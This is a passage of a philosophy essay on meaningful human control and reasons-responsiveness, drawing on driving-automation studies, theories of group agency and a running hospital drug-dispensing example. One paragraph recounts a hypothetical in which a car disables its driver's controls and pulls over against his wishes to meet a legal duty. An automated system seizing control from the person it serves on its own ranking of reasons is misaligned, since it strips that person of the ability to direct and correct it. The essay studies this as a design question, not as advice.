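Tracking concerns how often a system responds correctly, so it should be measurable. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, made an early attempt using interviews with 99 people who had used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They searched the transcripts for remarks about how safe drivers felt, or how much they trusted the car, while it accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept to its lane. For each remark, they judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. In all 37 instances where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not tracked their reasons. But it had also failed to track them in 13 of the 54 instances where drivers felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to take over, and one almost always kept a foot on the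 accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. The agreement between drivers' feelings and the car's tracking may partly result from the method, since the same remark was usually the evidence for both.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports a more controlled test, in which 24 people aged 23 to 36 drove along a simulated country road. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h, so they could only steer, and they had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. Each person drove once without automation, then eight times with it. Each automated drive took less than two minutes and included a silent failure, in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

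The experiment compared two ways of dividing control. Four of the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. The other four used traded control, in which the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel with more than a small force, and then gave way completely until the driver had eased off for more than a second. After each automated drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements such as that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The researchers took these statements from properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for systems under meaningful human control. They then compared the ratings with measurements of the driving.

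Drivers reacted to the failures much faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also intervened more often, used less maximum force on the wheel, and kept a somewhat longer time to collision. The researchers had predicted these four differences and four others, including smoother driving and less conflict between the driver's and the automation's forces, but found no evidence for the other four.

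The ratings matched the driving much less well. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between a rating and a measurement and confirmed only one, that drivers were less likely to say the car understood them when they and the automation pulled against each other more. Another link was statistically significant but opposite to the prediction. Drivers reported more control when they had reacted more slowly. The researchers suggest that a late reaction may require a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. With only 24 participants, most of them students or academics, the study could easily have missed weaker links, and the researchers present it mainly as a trial of the method.

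The one confirmed link is less encouraging than it looks, because the automation was following a prerecorded path and had no information about what any driver intended. Drivers felt that it understood them when its path happened to suit them. A system can therefore seem to people to track their reasons when the part they are judging does not respond to those reasons at all. The researchers acknowledge that feeling in control doesn't show that someone is in control.

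The measurements of the driving are better evidence about reactivity. A motorcyclist in the car's path is a sufficient reason to steer away, and the automation never did so by itself. Whenever a driver saw the danger and steered clear, the driver and car together acted differently from how the automation alone would have acted, and did so because of the motorcyclist. One such case is enough to prove weak reactivity. The repeated failures also show how quickly the combined system reacts and how close it comes to a crash, which a test for a single reaction would not.

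But reaction time includes both seeing the motorcyclist and turning the wheel, so a slow response could be a failure of receptivity or of reactivity. The researchers had also warned the drivers that the automation might fail and that they would need to intervene, so the results may not apply to people who expect it to work. Every failure involved the same kind of reason, a motorcyclist in the way, and the study examined only the drivers' control. The main measurements also don't test the conditional in the other direction, because they don't show how often drivers swerved when they had no need to. The hospital would have the same gap if it counted the dangerous orders it held but not the harmless ones.

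### A standard for design or for responsibility

The strongest argument for tracking is that designers can use it as a requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask them to identify the relevant people and reasons and to decide how responsive the system must be in its setting. An automated car, for example, should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions of the road. A hospital could send test orders for invented patients, some with allergies and some without, through its system every month and count the wrong releases and wrong holds. The managers could then set a limit for each kind of error and change the screens, the rule or the staffing until the system met it. Weak reactivity gives designers no comparable target, since the first justified hold in the records would prove it and no later failure could count against it.

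The strongest argument against treating tracking as a requirement for responsibility is that it may be too demanding. In a note to his 1987 essay, Fischer observes that the close fit between action and value in Nozick's account corresponds to strong reasons-responsiveness, a condition Fischer had rejected as too strong because it would excuse the book thief. He adds that Nozick treated tracking value as a kind of moral virtue and did not claim that responsibility requires it. *Phil. 169*, a handout, reports that Nozick eventually concluded that tracking was something people might be glad to have, but was not free will. It suggests that he had instead described what gives an action moral worth.

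The objection applies to the hospital too. If the pharmacists became so careless that the system fell below the threshold for allergies, its behaviour would, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's comparison, resemble that of someone acting under a phobia or a powerful drug. Those conditions usually excuse people, but it would be strange if severe enough carelessness excused the pharmacists.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have two possible replies. The first draws on their view that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may still meet the tracking condition, because the weapon follows the commander's own bad reasons. Similarly, one could say that the dispensing system tracks the pharmacists' wish to clear the queue. The pharmacists would then have no excuse, but a system that regularly gave patients dangerous drugs would count as tracking human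 reasons, and the condition would be much less useful to designers.

The better reply is that meaningful human control over a system requires tracking, but individual responsibility does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves describe a drunk driver who is responsible for a crash because of an earlier decision to drink, despite being incapacitated when it happened. On this reply, the 30 dangerous releases in a year show that the hospital must improve its system, but they do not excuse the pharmacist who approved Monday's order, had a working hold button and could have opened the allergy page.

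## Whose action counts as the system's

The definitions of weak reactivity and tracking both refer to what a system does, but neither explains when an event inside a system counts as the system's own action. Philosophers disagree about who acts in an arrangement of people and machines. Some hold that only people act and that the machinery is part of how they act. Others treat a well-organised system as an agent in its own right, or count its behaviour as action because it is sensitive to reasons, without deciding whether the system has a mind.

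### People acting through machines

When a carpenter drives in a nail with a hammer, the action is the carpenter's, not the hammer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a similar view of machines, which they count as part of the mechanism through which people act. The comparison is less obvious for a machine that makes some decisions itself, but Köhler (2020) defends the view for such machines in *Instrumental Robots*.

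Köhler grants that a self-driving car can be an agent, because it represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them. He calls it a minimal agent, since it lacks the capacities that responsibility requires, and puts animals and children in the same class. He is replying to Sven Nyholm, who had described such machines as supervised agents, meaning that they pursue goals within rules while someone with authority can stop them or take over. Nyholm concluded that the person and the machine act together, as colleagues might. Köhler accepts the description but argues that supervision is not enough for collaboration, which requires further capacities that the machines of the time lacked. People already use animals as instruments, and a handler can be responsible for what a dog does on command even though the dog is an agent too. Köhler thinks people have the same relation to supervised machines.

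On this view, "the dispensing system withheld a drug" is short for "a person withheld a drug, using the software as a calculator and the cabinet as a lock." The phrase "for that reason" then has its ordinary meaning, since a pharmacist who sees an allergy and places a hold is a person acting for a reason.

The view works best when one person uses everything else as a tool. In the hospital, the doctor relies on the pharmacist's check, the pharmacist relies on a rule that a committee wrote, and the managers decide how many orders each pharmacist handles, but none of them uses the whole arrangement that way.

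An organisation can even do something that all its decision-makers oppose. *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) describes a company board that is considering a safety device. The directors agree to install it if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can bear the cost. Each point has majority support, but every director rejects one of them and therefore opposes the device. If the board votes on the points separately and keeps to its agreement, the company installs the device anyway. The directors used the voting procedure, but none of them used it to get the device installed, so it is hard to say whose instrument the company was.

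### Organisations as agents

Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, answers the objection that companies are puppets controlled by outside forces. Hess argues that a company can act from its own reasons-responsive mechanism, the term Fischer and Ravizza use for what guidance control requires. The company's commitments guide its members but need not match any one member's outlook. Members can act on these commitments without intending to or knowing it, as long as they would have acted differently without them. In a passage that List quotes, Hess adds that people can create such commitments by doing their jobs, without ever being in a position to see them.

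List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency starts from conditions that any kind of agent could meet. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) says that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Even a thermostat can meet these conditions. List argues that companies really are agents, and do not merely look like them, because economists cannot explain how companies behave without treating them as agents. Lars Moen objects that explaining strategic behaviour by a group's members requires looking at the individuals. List accepts that some explanations must look at individuals, but denies that all of them can.

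An agent must also control what it does, and one might suspect that the employees do all the work while the company's "intention" does none. List and Pettit originally replied that there are two kinds of causation. A company's decision "programmes" for a result by making sure that someone or other brings it about, while particular employees implement it. List now prefers to ask what makes the difference. On his account, a company's intention causes an action if two conditionals are true:

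- without the intention, other things being equal, the action would not have happened;
- with the intention, but in slightly different circumstances, the action would still have happened.

Suppose a pharmacist places a hold because of the hospital's policy on allergies. Without the policy there would have been no hold, and if that pharmacist had been ill, a colleague would have placed it. The policy therefore explains the hold better than that pharmacist's attitudes do.

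Organisation also matters to weak reactivity because the imagined scenario is useful only if something about the system determines what it would do there. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) compares a company with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a child from drowning. The strangers act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change, so there is a fact about how it would act in other situations, at least within the range that its organisation equips it to handle.

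### Action without a group mind

Many philosophers deny that companies have beliefs and intentions. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, argues that companies can act even if these philosophers are right. On the standard theory of action, behaviour is an action if mental events cause it in the right way and connect it to the agent's reasons. Silver replaces "mental" with "internal". Only mental events can connect a person's behaviour to the person's reasons, but employees can make this connection for a company, because they understand what counts for and against its options and get it to respond.

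Silver's main example is Amazon's purchase of the grocery chain Whole Foods. Suppose analysts at Amazon had found that the purchase was worthwhile only below a certain price, and Amazon would have refused a higher one. The purchase would then have been sensitive to the price, and we could explain it without saying that Amazon had beliefs. Silver thinks it is easier to accept that a group behaves for reasons than that it has a mind. In a thought experiment by Ned Block, the people of China copy the pattern of signals in a single brain, and most readers doubt that China as a whole would feel pain. But if the same people coordinated so that China's behaviour suited the considerations bearing on it, readers would be less tempted to deny that China behaved for reasons, since behaving for a reason need not feel like anything.

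Silver's definition of action applies to one piece of behaviour at a time, so a system can act even if it rarely responds to reasons. In the hospital whose pharmacists place holds only during a fire, the hold can qualify as the system's action if the danger of the fire produced it through the pharmacist. The hospital would fail a separate test that Silver suggests for showing that groups are sensitive to reasons, which requires them to respond in a suitably high proportion of the scenarios that contain a sufficient reason to do otherwise. If failing that test meant that the system never acted at all, even its hold during a fire would not count as doing otherwise, and responding in one scenario would no longer be enough for weak reactivity.

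Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, gives an organisation's members a larger role. Only a moral agent can recognise moral reasons and respond to new ones, and Hormio argues that we can hold organisations responsible without treating them as moral agents. Their members are moral agents, but the organisation frames how they think. When the managers of an invented bakery discuss whether to sell biscuits, they consider the bakery's customers, resources and traditions rather than their own taste for biscuits, and the position they reach belongs to the bakery. Hormio calls organisations "moral actors", which can hold moral positions of their own and bear full responsibility for them.

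This division of labour fits the hospital case well. The pharmacist recognises the danger of giving amoxicillin to an allergic patient, while the hospital decides what the screen displays, how long the queue gets and what happens when someone presses the hold button. One person can therefore supply a system's receptivity while its reactivity depends largely on how other people have set it up.

### When some of the members are software

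Silver's argument is the easiest to extend to software. He imagines a program that takes in a company's market position, works out the best strategy and issues instructions to the employees. The program would connect the company's reasons to its behaviour, and Silver thinks the result would still be group action. But the program would have to represent those reasons. The dispensing software represents a patient's weight and kidney function, so it can help the hospital respond to them. It does nothing with allergies, so only the pharmacist can connect an allergy to a hold.

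List's conditions also carry over, since they don't mention people. He sees no reason in principle why sophisticated robots could not be responsible agents, and *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively defends the view that AI systems might qualify under certain conditions, as companies might.

Hess's and Pettit's accounts are harder to extend to the dosing software. Hess counts as members those agents whose actions consistently shape the company's commitments and respond to them in turn, whatever their job title. The software may do something similar, but Hess describes a company as made up of human agents. Pettit requires members to go along with the organisation knowingly, even if they do so only for the wages. He also regards a beehive as an agent, but says its members play their parts more or less mechanically. The dosing software does not knowingly go along with anything,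 so on Pettit's account it fits better among the procedures that the staff accept than among the members.

Hormio sets a firmer limit, holding that an organisation cannot be a moral actor if none of its members are moral agents. Suppose the hospital replaced the pharmacist with a program that applied the allergy rule perfectly. The cabinet would stay shut whenever an allergy was on record, but nobody handling the order could notice a danger that the rule had missed. Hormio warns that without people who can take in new moral concerns, an organisation's moral position would stay fixed.

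It also matters what part people play in the action. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a group of people and AI agents is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires people to play an appropriate part in producing the action. An ethics committee that never sees individual orders would not be enough to make the hospital culpable for a particular release. Storrs-Fox also considers holding the human members responsible as a separate group, but objects that a company's left-handed employees do not form an agent, because only the company coordinates them. The human members of a mixed group may be no better coordinated without the software.

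Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, raises the different problem that designers decide what a machine will seek and how it will choose. He compares this to secretly manipulating a person's desires. He argues that companies, which people also design, escape the problem through their human members, although he allows that a machine designed loosely enough might escape it too. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, similarly argue that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires.

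These arguments count against holding software responsible, but not against including it in a system's reactions. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, manipulation undermines a person's ownership of a mechanism, but the mechanism may still react to reasons. Similarly, a program could help a hospital react to a patient's allergy without being responsible for anything.

### Three ways to keep the cabinet shut

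In each of the following cases, a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, and the drug stays in the cabinet because of something a staff member does.

Suppose the software proposes a dose as usual, and the pharmacist overrides it by placing a hold, as the allergy rule requires. The system has acted differently than it did on Monday, and all the accounts can agree on this. The pharmacist used the equipment to withhold the drug, the pharmacist acted on the hospital's commitment to its rule, and the allergy affected the cabinet through someone whose job is to respond to allergies. It doesn't matter that the software proposed its usual dose, since a person can likewise have an impulse to do something and decide against it.

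A nurse who breaks the rules is a harder case. The pharmacist approves the order, and the hospital forbids nurses to interfere with approved orders, but a nurse who has read the patient's record jams a trolley against the cabinet door. The nurse works for the hospital, acts because of the allergy and keeps the drug from the patient. On Köhler's view, a person has clearly done otherwise, but by obstructing the equipment rather than using it. On Hess's test, if the nurse would not have acted without the hospital's training on allergies, the hospital's commitments helped to produce the act, which is a reason to call it the hospital's. Pettit's account counts against calling it the hospital's, because it holds that members of a group agent accept particular roles under an authority they all recognise, and nobody gave the nurse this role.

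An action can break a written rule and still count as the system's. On Monday the pharmacist broke a rule by approving an order that required a hold, but the release was still the system's doing because the pharmacist had the power to approve orders and used it badly. The nurse, by contrast, has no power over approved orders.

Written rules do not always show who has which power. Hormio imagines a company with a written plan for equal opportunities in its 200 warehouses, whose managers are relaxed about carrying it out. The company's conduct is then better evidence of its values than the plan. Similarly, if the nurses had been stopping dangerous releases for years and the pharmacists had come to rely on it, stopping them would be part of the nurses' role, whatever the rulebook said. The system would then have done otherwise when the nurse blocked the door.

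If the nurse's act was a single, unexpected intervention, it is better to say that the nurse did otherwise and the system did not. Someone about to throw a glass has not held back if a friend seizes their arm. This judgment relies on the idea of a settled role, which is vague because no particular number of interventions turns a habit into a role. But if any helpful act by anyone in the building counted as the system's, the system would get credit every time somebody rescued a patient from it.

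In the last case, the pharmacist approves the order, but a technician repairing a light unplugs the cabinet to free a socket, so the door stays locked. The technician had permission to work there and caused the drug to stay inside, but did not act because of the allergy. List says that what an agent does under its own control must not be a "sub-agential fluke", such as a reflex or a spasm. Losing power is the dispensing system's equivalent of a spasm, so the system has not done otherwise in the sense that weak reactivity requires. However, unplugging the cabinet is not always a fluke. If the hospital told its technicians to cut the power whenever the allergy database failed, and one did so for that reason, the system would have withheld the drug, just as it would have if the pharmacist had pressed the hold button.

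Silver draws a similar conclusion about people with much more authority than a technician. He says that if managers push through a purchase that the company has no reason to make, the company does something but does not perform a corporate action. An authorised role is therefore not enough to make a person's action the system's if the action has no connection to the system's reasons.

Causal contribution cannot decide these cases either. The usual test, whether someone made a difference to the outcome, is sometimes too strict. List points out that when a motion passes by a wide margin, no single voter made a difference. Similarly, if two hospital pharmacists check every order, both might place a hold when either hold alone would keep the cabinet shut. Neither pharmacist then makes a difference, but the system plainly withholds the drug. List mentions a looser test, on which an act contributes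 if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Both holds pass this test, but unplugging the cable passes it too.

Whether a system has done otherwise depends on the final outcome at a boundary chosen beforehand. For the dispensing system, that outcome is whether the drug leaves the cabinet. If a nurse uses the override key to get round a pharmacist's hold, the drug still leaves, so the system has not done otherwise. If the cabinet releases the drug and a nurse throws it away at the bedside, the ward as a whole may have reacted to the allergy, but the dispensing system has done the same as it did on Monday. The boundary has to be chosen beforehand because someone who could move it afterwards could always extend the system to include whoever happened to react.

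### What must stay the same

A hold on Tuesday is evidence about Monday's release only if the same kind of arrangement was in place on both days. A change of shift does not normally alter the arrangement. Pettit requires a group agent to keep its way of responding to new circumstances when its staff change, and Hormio notes that the University of Oxford is the same university it was in 1478, although none of its members are the same. If another pharmacist takes over the same screen, with the same duties and powers, the dispensing system is still the same kind of arrangement.

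The replacement should be someone the hospital's ordinary hiring, training and rota could have put there on Monday. An allergy specialist who rechecked every patient's history by hand would be doing a different job. Hormio also accepts that a sudden, large change of membership, such as a whole department resigning, can change an organisation's identity. Even when the system stays the same after a replacement, a question about one pharmacist can't be answered by looking at another. If Monday's pharmacist would never open an allergy page for any reason, but the colleagues on the rota would, the dispensing system could be weakly reactive even though that pharmacist's way of deciding was not.

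A software update that only makes the typeface clearer or corrects a drug name leaves the arrangement much as it was. An update that makes the software block every order that conflicts with an allergy record adds a new route, meaning a path by which a reason registered in one part of a system reaches a part that can change the outcome. On Monday, the route from the allergy record to the cabinet ran through the pharmacist, who had to open the page. When the updated software blocks an order, this shows that the new route works, but not that the old one did.

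Software that learns can change without anyone installing an update. Köhler describes systems that use data to modify the procedures they use for their main tasks. The relevant version of the dosing software is the one that was running when the cabinet released the drug on Monday. If the software had learned over the following summer to block such orders, its behaviour in the autumn would be poor evidence about that release.

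The same problem is sharper when the hospital rewrites a procedure after an accident. Suppose Monday's patient falls seriously ill, and a committee changes the procedure so that the cabinet will not accept an approval until the pharmacist has opened the allergy page. A month later an identical order arrives, and the pharmacist opens the page, sees the allergy and places a hold. The new system has reacted to an allergy, but this does not show that the old one could have done so, because nothing in the old system made the pharmacist open the page. If a mechanic repaired the faulty steering in Fischer's example, the car could then turn left, but it still could not have turned left before the repair. The old dispensing system may well have been weakly reactive, but the evidence must come from how that system would have worked before the change.

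The hospital did respond to a reason when it rewrote the procedure after a patient came to harm, and Hormio argues that praising or blaming an organisation would make no sense if it could not change in this way. But the hospital responded through its process for making rules. The rewriting is good evidence that this process is weakly reactive, which matters if one asks whether the hospital is responsible for having had a bad procedure. It is not evidence about the process that released the drug, because a committee that takes weeks to change a rule could not have stopped Monday's order. The answer would be different if the old procedure had allowed the pharmacist to ring a duty manager with the power to suspend releases at once, because a route through the manager would then already have existed on Monday.

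Some changes after an accident leave the system's design as it was. If the managers only reminded the pharmacists of the allergy rule, and the pharmacists then began to open the allergy page and place holds, they would be using the same screen, button and powers as before. Those holds would be fair evidence that the arrangement that released the drug on Monday could have withheld it.

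## What counts as a sufficient reason for the system

Even if a hold is clearly the dispensing system's own action, it shows weak reactivity only if there was sufficient reason to place it. On Monday the patient's record listed a penicillin allergy, the pharmacist wanted to clear the queue, and the hospital's rule required a hold. Each of these could be called a reason, but they don't all favour the same action. The phrase "sufficient reason" leaves open what kind of thing a reason is, whose reason it must be when several people are involved, and how strong it must be. These questions rarely matter when someone is deciding whether to buy a concert ticket, because the price is a fact, it matters to the buyer, and the buyer does the weighing. In a hospital, a fact can matter to one person and be weighed by another, so the verdict on Monday's release depends on how these questions are answered.

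### Facts and motives

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which move someone to act. In the paper's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work, and her motivating reason is her belief that it will rain together with her desire not to get wet. On the most widely held view, normative reasons are facts, so if it isn't going to rain, Alida has no normative reason to take the umbrella. People can be wrong about the facts or about what those facts count in favour of. A pharmacist might trust a clerical error in the record, or might know about a patient's penicillin allergy but not see it as a reason to withhold amoxicillin.

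Veluwenkamp argues that research on tracking had mixed up the two kinds of reason. He quotes Calvert and colleagues, who wrote about convoys of automated trucks and used "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour, such as intentions and plans. He thinks the confusion matters in practice because designers need to know what a system should respond to, and people's intentions can conflict with the reasons they have.

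Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, starting from the people whom theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to excuse. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, such as a desire for a high and a belief that the drug will produce it, and so does someone under hypnosis. If control consisted in responding to motivating reasons, both would have it. But the addict cannot act on the facts that count against taking the drug, such as that stopping would lead to a better life. Lack of control must therefore be a failure to respond to normative reasons. Since the tracking condition gets much of its plausibility from these theories, Veluwenkamp concludes that it should concern normative reasons too.

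The argument also applies to weak reactivity. If a "sufficient" reason were just a motive strong enough to move someone, anyone who deliberately did otherwise would have had sufficient reason to, simply because they did it. For example, if held orders passed to the night shift, the pharmacist might place a hold on an order on a busy evening just to get rid of it. The drug would stay in the cabinet because of the pharmacist's motive, but the pharmacist would not have looked at the allergy page and would have done the same to a patient who urgently needed the drug. If this hold proved weak reactivity, the condition would exclude little more than systems in which no motive could change the outcome, such as one with a disconnected hold button.

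Motives still matter, because the definition of weak reactivity also requires the system to do otherwise *for* the sufficient reason. Veluwenkamp observes that when people make no mistakes, the normative reason is part of what they have in mind when they act. For example, the pharmacist places a hold because they correctly believe that the patient is allergic. The allergy is the sufficient reason, and the pharmacist's belief connects it to the hold. If software blocks the order automatically, nobody needs to have a belief about this patient, and the connection has to come from the designers' intention to protect allergic patients.

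Facts about a patient's record should count as reasons, as well as medical facts. Suppose the pharmacist places a hold because of an allergy entry that turns out to be a clerical error. The drug would have done no harm, so if only medical facts counted, the hold would resemble Alida's umbrella on a dry day. But the record does list an allergy, and that counts in favour of holding the order until someone has checked. This wider reading suits a dispensing system better, since the system usually has access to information about a patient's allergies only through records and what people report. Even on this reading, an entry that the pharmacist knows to be false gives no reason to wait.

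Some philosophers, called reason internalists, hold that people's normative reasons depend on what they want, or on what they would want in some ideal condition. On the simplest version, a pharmacist who cared only about the queue might have no reason to hold the order. Veluwenkamp notes that many find it hard to accept a similar result, that an immoral person with no wish to be good would have no reason to improve. If internalists appeal to ideal wants instead, he replies, then a system should track those and not people's actual wants. So the pharmacist's actual wish to clear the queue would settle what the dispensing system had sufficient reason to do only if the simplest version were true.

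### Whose reasons

The tracking condition's only explicit limit on whose reasons a system should respond to is that they must be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system that does not always follow its operator can still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, such as designers, programmers or legislators. Deciding whose reasons are relevant means deciding which values the system should follow, so people who agree that tracking is necessary may still disagree about whether a particular system achieves it.

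Their standard is permissive enough that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. In one of their cases, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Because the weapon tracks the commander's own bad reasons, an unlawful attack can count as deliberate on their account, and the commander as culpable.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's argument. The facts that make the attack unlawful count against it, and the weapon does not respond to them. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon seems to fail the condition, and the commander lacks meaningful control over an attack that went as planned. Weak reactivity avoids the problem. Suppose the commander would have called off the attack on learning that it would lead to a court martial. The commander and the weapon together would then have done otherwise for a sufficient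 reason. One can therefore hold the commander responsible without counting the unlawful aim as a good reason.

If anyone's aims could count as sufficient reasons, the hospital would meet the condition of weak reactivity too easily. A pharmacist who withheld amoxicillin from a patient out of spite would be enough to show that the system could react to reasons. But the condition would be too hard to meet if everyone's aims had to agree, because the doctor wants the drug quickly, the managers want a short queue and the rule committee wants every allergy checked. We therefore need some way of ranking these aims.

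Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, rank reasons from near to distant by how closely they influence what a system does. A car might turn right because the driver intends to steer right, and the driver may intend this because of a plan to leave the motorway, a plan to get home and a wish to be well rested for work. Near reasons are simpler and usually closer in time to the behaviour. The most distant ones include laws and social norms, which typically come from governments and other institutions. Only the order matters, so an instruction to steer a vehicle on Mars can be the nearest reason even if it takes 14 minutes to have an effect.

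Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to explain what went wrong in a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The driver had not touched the controls for a long time. The car followed his near intention to let it drive, but did not respond to his more distant intention to arrive safely, since it neither detected the lorry nor recognised that he was not going to intervene. They suggest that it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes the system more responsive to the relevant human reasons.

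They offer a simple procedure as an example of how designers could settle conflicts. The system should follow the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, John is driving home late at night and comes upon a crash. He would rather not stop, but the car disables his controls and pulls over, because the legal duty to help is more distant than his plan to get home. The procedure also favours holding Monday's order, because the pharmacist's wish to clear the queue conflicts with the hospital's rule and is nearer to the cabinet door.

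The procedure gives the right answer on Monday, but a reason's distance from an action is a poor measure of its importance. A hospital's five-year plan to cut staffing costs is more distant from the cabinet's action than a pharmacist's intention to check one patient's record, but that doesn't make the plan a better guide to what the cabinet should do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't claim otherwise. They say that other procedures could give more weight to individual freedom, and that people can reasonably disagree about which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp adds that the scale of distance doesn't separate good reasons from mere motives, because people can have either at any distance.

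### Reasons that apply to everyone

Even if a system responds to exactly the right reasons, it may be unclear who controls it. Veluwenkamp draws on a distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. If someone should visit a woman in hospital because she is their mother, the reason is agent-relative. If they should visit because it would make a patient happier, the reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could do the same has it too. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

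Proponents of tracking often use it to work out who is responsible for what a system does, assuming that the people whose reasons the system tracks are in control of it. Veluwenkamp argues that this cannot work if all normative reasons are agent-neutral. Any reason the operator has would also be a reason for the designer, so reasons could not be used to distinguish the two. He imagines a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That aim is admirable, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, we could not work out from its aim whom to hold responsible.

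Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Proponents could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the third response, which is to assign responsibility through the tracing condition instead of tracking. The tracing condition requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

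Baum and colleagues try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to people's roles. Their main example is an AI agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group. Each meeting the agent declines may be reasonable to decline, but over a week the refusals may fall mostly on students, whom the head has a duty to mentor. That duty is one of the distant reasons the head should spell out for the agent in advance. It binds the head as the supervisor of these particular students, even if its ultimate basis is something that everyone has reason to value. Baum and colleagues say that when the agent follows this duty, it tracks the head's reasons and not just reasons in general. They accept that their answer covers only systems with someone in a suitable role.

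Roles help less when several people share the work. The allergy gives the pharmacist a reason to place a hold, the doctor a reason to choose another drug, and the committee a reason to write a rule. A closed cabinet fits all three reasons, so the fact that the system withholds drugs from allergic patients doesn't show whose reason it is responding to. To find out, one would have to trace the path from the allergy record to the cabinet door and see who acted along the way. That is closer to Veluwenkamp's solution than to tracking alone.

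The worry is less serious for weak reactivity, which is not meant to show whose control is being exercised. Fischer and Ravizza address that question with a separate requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. The danger to an allergic patient can therefore count as a reason for the dispensing system to withhold a drug, even if it is a reason for everyone.

Someone still has to decide which reasons bear on the system, and the hospital's rule is a useful but incomplete guide. Suppose a nurse tells the pharmacist about an unrecorded allergy, and the pharmacist places a hold. The hold is an excellent response to a reason, even though the rule did not require it. Now suppose the software still contains a rule, left over from a test, to hold every order for patients whose surnames begin with Q. A hold under that rule follows the hospital's procedures but serves no purpose. It is better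 to count the facts that people in the system's roles ought to take into account, given that the system exists to supply drugs safely, whether or not a rule mentions them.

### How strong a reason

A consideration can count in favour of a hold without being sufficient for one, because sufficiency depends on how all the relevant considerations weigh against each other. Baum and colleagues stress that practical reasons are open to defeat, meaning that a conclusion they support may fail once further facts come to light. A patient's mild rash after penicillin many years ago is a reason to hold an order for amoxicillin, but perhaps not a sufficient one if the patient has a life-threatening infection and no other drug is suitable.

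The original definition of weak reactivity does not distinguish reasons that only just justify doing otherwise from overwhelming ones, so Fred, who would leave his house only to escape a fire, meets the condition. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (Waller, 2014) proposes to fix this by separating weakly sufficient from strongly sufficient reasons. The following definitions adapt that distinction to the hospital and are not in Waller's wording. A reason to withhold a drug is *weakly sufficient* if it justifies withholding it, and *strongly sufficient* if it is also so pressing that almost any pharmacist would act on it, whatever their habits. A missing kidney test might be weakly sufficient for a routine order, while a fire in the building is strongly sufficient. To exclude cases like Fred's, the condition would have to require a reaction to at least one reason that is sufficient but not strongly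 sufficient.

This change would exclude the hospital whose pharmacists place holds only during a fire. But that result depends on whether a reason's strength is how much it justifies or how powerfully it moves people, and these can differ. A severe allergy seems to justify a hold at least as well as a fire does, although only the fire gets these pharmacists to act. If strength meant justification alone, the fire would not clearly be a stronger reason than an ordinary allergy warning, and this hospital might pass the repaired test. The adapted definition can therefore use the facts to determine whether a reason is sufficient, but it has to refer to how the reason usually motivates people to determine whether it is too drastic to be good evidence of reactivity.

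Fischer and Ravizza think a person can be responsible for an action even if only a drastic reason would have stopped them. In their reply to Michael Bratman, they discuss Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have secretly implanted an extremely strong urge to hit her friend. She would resist it if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. They think she is not responsible for the attack because the implanted mechanism is not her own. Fred's phobia developed in a more ordinary way, so they hold him responsible for staying at home.

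### Moral and non-moral reasons

Fischer and Ravizza restrict the content of the reasons an agent must be able to recognise. As Todd and Tognazzini set out the theory, a mechanism must be receptive to a pattern of reasons that includes some moral ones, but it can show its reactivity by responding to a non-moral reason. A shoplifter who sees that stealing is wrong, but would have stopped only to avoid a fine, can meet both requirements. Someone who understood fines perfectly but could not recognise any moral reason would fail the receptivity requirement.

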